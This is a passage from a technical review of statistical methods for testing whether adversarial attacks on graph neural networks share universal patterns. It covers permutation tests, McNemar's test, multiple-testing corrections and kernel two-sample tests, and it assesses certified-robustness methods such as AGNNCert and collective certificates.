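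This formula assumes that every edit has the same 30% chance of falling in the category and that the edits are independent. Real attacks meet neither condition, so a permutation test is safer. For each target, the test randomly draws as many additions and deletions as the attack made, from the edits the attack was allowed to make on that target. It counts how many of these edits fall in the category, then repeats the procedure, say, 9,999 times. If nine of the random sets have at least as many edits in the category as the attack did, the p-value is $(9+1)/(9999+1) = 0.001$.

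Several edits on one target also provide less evidence than the same number on different targets. With $m$ edits per target and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the variance of the category's share grows by the factor

$$1 + (m-1)\rho .$$

If the 100 edits consist of five for each of 20 targets and $\rho = 0.5$, the factor is 3. Then $z$ falls from 3.3 to 1.9, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

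An attack may also use the same node against many targets. In the GUARD study, 50 nodes received nearly 90% of the choices on Cora. If one popular node accounted for all 45 edits in the example, there would be a 30% chance that the category contained it by chance. A test that draws new edits separately for each target would not account for this reuse. A better test keeps the attack's edits as they are and shuffles the category labels among the nodes. Shuffling only among nodes with the same class and a similar degree also tests whether the category adds anything beyond those two properties.

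Some patterns are shapes formed by several links rather than categories of nodes. Research on network motifs, which are small subgraphs that occur unusually often in a network, compares the real network with a standard null model, a set of random networks in which every node keeps its number of links. A program generates these by repeatedly replacing two links, a–b and c–d, with a–d and c–b, the same swap that evades Nettack's degree test. It skips a swap if a new link already exists or would join a node to itself. If the real network contains $N$ copies of a subgraph, and the random networks contain $\bar{N}$ on average with standard deviation $s$, the excess in standard deviations is $(N - \bar{N})/s$.

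In a network of two separate triangles, each of the six nodes has two links. There are 70 ways to link six named nodes so that each has two neighbours, of which 60 form a single ring and 10 form two triangles. A network chosen at random from these 70 therefore has two triangles one time in seven, so finding them is weak evidence that triangles occur more often than chance would predict.

Random swaps also destroy homophily, so any subgraph that is common within classes may look over-represented. Allowing a swap only when b and d belong to the same class avoids this, because it preserves the number of links between each pair of classes.

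The swaps should involve only the links that the attack added. Each node then keeps its number of new links but gets different partners, so the test shows whether the new links form a pattern that those numbers do not explain. Swapping the links of the whole network could instead pick out a subgraph that is common in Cora but has no role in attacks on it.

### Testing the effect

To test whether a pattern causes errors, researchers can attack each target twice, once with the pattern and once with a control edit of the same size. In an invented example with 200 targets, the pattern causes 90 errors and the control causes 70.

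| | Correct after the control | Wrong after the control |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after the pattern | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong after the pattern | 30 | 60 |

McNemar's test uses only the 40 targets on which the two edits had different results. If the pattern were no better than the control, each of these targets would be equally likely to fail under either edit. With $b = 30$ failures under the pattern alone and $c = 10$ under the control alone, the test statistic is

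$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{20^2}{40} = 10 .$$

The paired test gives a p-value of about 0.002. Pairing removes the variation that arises because some targets are easy to fool with any edit. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated samples would give a p-value of about 0.04. The error rates differ by 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 16.

The control should link the target to nodes of the same class as those the pattern links it to. This also reduces the problem of edits that change the true label. On the synthetic graphs in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, a false link has the same effect on the most likely label whichever node of a given class it connects to. Any difference between the effects of two such edits must therefore come from the neural network.

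McNemar's test covers one trained network and one version of the pattern. Training the network or searching for the pattern again may give a different result, so the whole attack needs repeating. Zang and colleagues report all ten runs of GUA on Cora:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 5 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
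| Success rate (%) | 78.0 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 86.6 | 88.0 | 87.4 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 80.9 |

The mean is 84.2% and the standard deviation is $s = 3.7$ points. For ten runs, the 95% interval for the mean is

$$84.2 \pm 2.26 \cdot \frac{3.7}{\sqrt{10}} ,$$

or about 81.6% to 86.8%. This describes the average over many runs, and eight of the ten individual runs lie outside it. It also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of test nodes. For a single set of anchors, a sample of 1,000 nodes has a standard error of about 1.2 points, even if the nodes are independent.

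The baseline of confident nodes from one class succeeded on 79.64% of targets, which is below the interval. But this figure is also an average, and the paper doesn't report its spread. GUA's advantage over the baseline is 4.6 points. If ten baseline runs also had a standard deviation of 3.7 points, the interval for that advantage would run from 1.1 to 8.0 points. With a standard deviation of 8 points, it would run from −1.5 to 10.6. The advantage would stop being significant at a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. That much variation is plausible if the anchors' class differs between runs, since the success of Dai and colleagues' attack on Cora ranged from 55% to 95% depending on the class.

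The number of anchors also varied between GUA's runs. Its correlation with the success rate is 0.79, and each extra anchor goes with a gain of about 1.8 points. The baseline always used eight anchors. GUA averaged 7.9, which is close enough for a fair comparison of means, but differences in the number of anchors account for about 60% of the variance between its runs. A better design would give GUA and the baseline the same trained network, class and number of anchors in each run, then analyse the ten differences in success rate.

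### Testing many graphs and models

Testing more targets from the same graph can make an estimate for that graph more precise, but it provides little evidence about other graphs. Each graph therefore counts as only one observation when testing a claim about graphs in general.

The simplest test is the sign test, which counts the graphs on which the pattern outperforms the control. If the pattern has no general effect, it is equally likely to do better or worse than the control on each graph. If five graphs all give the same result, the two-sided p-value is $2 \cdot (1/2)^5 = 0.0625$, and with six it is 0.031. Significance at the 5% level therefore requires at least six graphs, or nine if one of them gives the opposite result.

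Alom and colleagues evaluated GOttack on five graphs, so even complete agreement among them would not have been statistically significant. Nettack chose category 1518 more often than expected on four of the five (p = 0.375). The excess in the category's share ranged from −1 percentage point on BlogCatalog to 88 on Pol.Blogs, with an average of 35 and a 95% interval of about −10 to 80. The preference is clear on some of these graphs, but five are too few to predict whether it will appear on another graph.

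The study's 155 combinations of graph, model and budget reuse these graphs, so they don't add independent examples. The graphs may not be independent of each other either, because Cora, Citeseer and PubMed are all citation networks. A sample for a general claim should also include social networks, web pages and heterophilous graphs.

Clustered resampling accounts for the grouping. From five graphs with 40 targets each, a program draws five graphs with replacement, so one graph may appear twice and another not at all. It keeps each drawn graph's targets together, or resamples them within the graph, and averages the effect. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages forms the interval. With so few graphs, the method is unreliable and its intervals tend to be too narrow. If results within a graph have a correlation of 0.1, the factor given earlier is $1 + 39 \cdot 0.1 =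 4.9$, so the 200 targets provide about as much information as 41 independent ones.

Claims that a pattern holds across models also need tests on different designs. The networks in Campi and colleagues' transfer test differ only in their random starting weights, so they are repeated runs of one design. The most informative experiment tests every model on every graph and reports each combination, because an average can hide a reversal such as the one between the GCN and the GIN in Wan and colleagues' attacks on communities.

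### Correcting for many patterns

A study that tests many patterns is likely to find some that appear significant by chance. Campi and colleagues report 45 p-values in their table comparing subgraph counts before and after their attacks. If all 45 null hypotheses were true and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be $1 - 0.95^{45} \approx 90\%$.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives $0.05/45 \approx 0.0011$. Of the 45 p-values, 35 are below 0.05 and 32 are below the corrected threshold. The three that lose significance are 0.0067, 0.0095 and 0.04, so the correction changes little in this table. The table's main weaknesses are that it has no random-edit control and that its test ignores the pairing of the graphs.

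Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false finding, which is strict for an exploratory search. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of findings that are false to, say, 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most $0.05\,k/45$, where $k$ is its rank, and accepts that one and all smaller ones. In this table it accepts 34 of the 45. The next p-value, 0.04, is slightly above its limit of 0.039.

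The correction matters much more for orbits. Testing all 73 orbits lowers the Bonferroni threshold to 0.0007, and testing all 2,628 pairs lowers it to 0.00002. The hypothetical result with $z \approx 3.3$ would fail both. If researchers had chosen the category using other data, they would need only one test, and the same result would count as strong evidence.

### Comparing whole graphs

For attacks on graph classifiers, researchers may want to know whether the edited graphs differ from randomly edited ones in any way, not just in their number of triangles. A kernel two-sample test can show this. A kernel $k(G,H)$ is a similarity score for two graphs, based for example on how many copies of each small subgraph they contain. The test compares the similarity within the two groups with the similarity between them:

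$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(G,G') + \mathbb{E}\,k(H,H') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(G,H) .$$

Here $G$ and $G'$ are attacked graphs, and $H$ and $H'$ are randomly edited ones. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero if the two groups have the same distribution and, with a suitable kernel, positive otherwise.

Unlike a t-test, a test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect a change in spread. Suppose two randomly edited graphs have 20 triangles each, and two attacked graphs have 10 and 30. Both groups average 20. With the kernel $k = e^{-(x-y)^2/200}$, where $x$ and $y$ are the triangle counts, the average similarity is 1 within the random group, 0.57 within the attacked group and 0.61 between them, so $\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 1 + 0.57 - 2 \cdot 0.61 \approx 0.35$. The test would suit Campi and colleagues' data, in which attacks made both very low and very high counts more common.

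To find the p-value, researchers would make an attacked and a randomly edited version of each original graph. They would randomly swap the two labels within each pair and recalculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), repeating this thousands of times. A significant result doesn't identify the pattern, and the test can only detect differences that the kernel measures. For example, a kernel that counts subgraphs of three and four nodes may miss a six-node pattern.

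### Planting a pattern to check the test

A test that finds no pattern may be too weak to detect one. Researchers can check by planting a known pattern and measuring how often the test detects it.

In the invented example with 100 edits and a category of 30%, researchers could start with random edits and replace some with edits from the category. To detect the excess 80% of the time at the 5% level, they would have to replace about 19 edits, raising the category's share to 43%. If the analysis covers all 2,628 orbit pairs, they would have to replace about 34. The test could easily miss a weaker preference.

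Researchers can use a backdoor to test whether their search for universal patterns can find one that exists. They plant a trigger subgraph during training, then run the search without specifying which subgraph they planted. If the search misses the trigger, its failure to find a pattern in an ordinarily trained network is weak evidence that none exists.

### Showing that no universal pattern exists

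A failed search is evidence only against the patterns it covered. If a pattern fools none of 300 independent targets, its true success rate is probably below 1%. Testing all 30 graphlets of up to five nodes would support a negative claim about those graphlets under the placement rules used, but not about larger ones.

A certificate can support a much broader claim. It is a proof that no edit within a given budget changes a particular prediction. A universal rule with the same budget makes one of those edits, so it can't change the prediction either. For any rule with at most $\Delta$ flips,

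$$\text{fooling rate} \le 1 - \text{share of targets certified at } \Delta .$$

Most papers report certified accuracy, the share of targets that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. Subtracting this from 1 gives an upper limit on the error rate under any universal attack, including errors the classifier makes without an attack.

Li and Wang (2025), in *AGNNCert*, obtain certificates by letting a network vote. A hash function assigns every link to one of $T$ subgraphs, the network classifies the target in each subgraph, and the label with the most votes wins. Adding or deleting one link affects only one subgraph, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning label $a$ has $c_a$ votes and the runner-up $b$ has $c_b$, the prediction is safe against

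$$M = \left\lfloor \frac{c_a - c_b - \mathbb{1}[a > b]}{2} \right\rfloor$$

flips. The last term, which is 0 or 1, accounts for the rule that breaks ties. With 70 votes to 20 and ties broken in favour of the winner, $M$ is 25. That many flips could at most produce a tie of 45 to 45.

In Li and Wang's experiments, certified accuracy was about 70% for node classification with a budget of 200 edits, and about 60% for graph classification with a budget of 10. Linking every pair among five nodes takes at most ten flips, so no universal subgraph of that size could raise the graph classifier's error rate above about 40%, wherever the attacker places it. A second version of the method keeps all of a node's outgoing links in one subgraph, so an injected node counts as one edit however many links it has. This version would also cover patches of injected nodes like GUAP's.

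These limits apply to the voting classifier, not to an ordinary GCN, so they don't contradict GUA's success. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker edits the graph after training. Voting lowers accuracy slightly, from 73% to between 68% and 70% on Cora-ML, but it takes about $T$ times as much computation. On a network of 2.4 million Amazon products, the test time rose from 1.1 to 107 seconds.

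A high certified rate may also mean that the classifier hardly uses links. Since $M$ can't exceed half the number of votes, a budget of 200 requires at least 400 subgraphs. On Cora-ML, which has 8,416 links, each subgraph would have about 21 links among 2,995 nodes. Most nodes would have no neighbours, so the network would have to classify them by their features alone.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, therefore compare certificates with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network that ignores links. Changing the links cannot affect an MLP, so its certified accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy at every budget. A GNN certificate below that level is of little value. PGNNCert, an earlier certificate with a similar voting scheme, fell below the MLP on every dataset they tested. The 70% in *AGNNCert* needs the same comparison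 before it can count as evidence about networks that use the graph.

ST-GPA defends against poisoning, in which the attacker edits the graph before training. It trains a GNN on each subgraph, adds artificial links between nodes that the GNN confidently assigns to the same class, and trains a second GNN on the result. With 800 subgraphs, its certified accuracy exceeded the MLP's on Cora-ML and PubMed, and its accuracy without an attack was typically 70% to 80%. The artificial links rely on homophily, so the method is poorly suited to heterophilous graphs. Generating them also takes too much computation on a graph as large as OGBN-Arxiv.

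Certified rates can fall quickly as the attacker's budget grows. On a two-class version of Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues certified 66.5% of nodes when the attacker could change 5% of the training labels, but 36.2% when the attacker could change 10%. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes certified methods as still limited to restricted attacks and modest budgets.

A certificate can be missing even when no universal attack exists, because the proof may be too weak or each target may need a different edit. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) addresses the second problem for ordinary neural networks. Suppose a one-number perturbation $v$ between −1.5 and 1.5 fools a network on input A if $v > 1$ and on input B if $v < -1$. Certifying each input separately can't rule out a fooling rate of 100%, because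 both inputs are vulnerable, but no single $v$ fools the network on both.

The RACoon verifier analyses the inputs together. For each input, it calculates a lower bound on the margin between the correct label's score and the highest other score, then looks for the perturbation that minimises the larger of the two bounds. If that minimum is at least zero, every perturbation leaves at least one input correctly classified. In the example, the margins are $1 - v$ and $1 + v$, and the larger one is never below 1. An equivalent method for graphs would require the attacker to use the same anchors against every target.

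*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) does something similar for an attacker who edits a graph once to fool a GNN on many nodes. Suppose 100 targets lie in separate parts of a graph, each takes three flips to fool, and the attacker has 30 flips. Every target is vulnerable on its own, so certifying each one separately guarantees none of them, yet the attacker can fool the network on at most ten. Accounting for this raised the average number of feature changes the certificate could cover on Citeseer from 7 to 351. The method can also assume a limit on how many nodes the attacker controls, so it suits a fixed set of anchors whose links change only once. It doesn't cover GUA, which starts from the original graph for each target and so can spend its whole budget every time.
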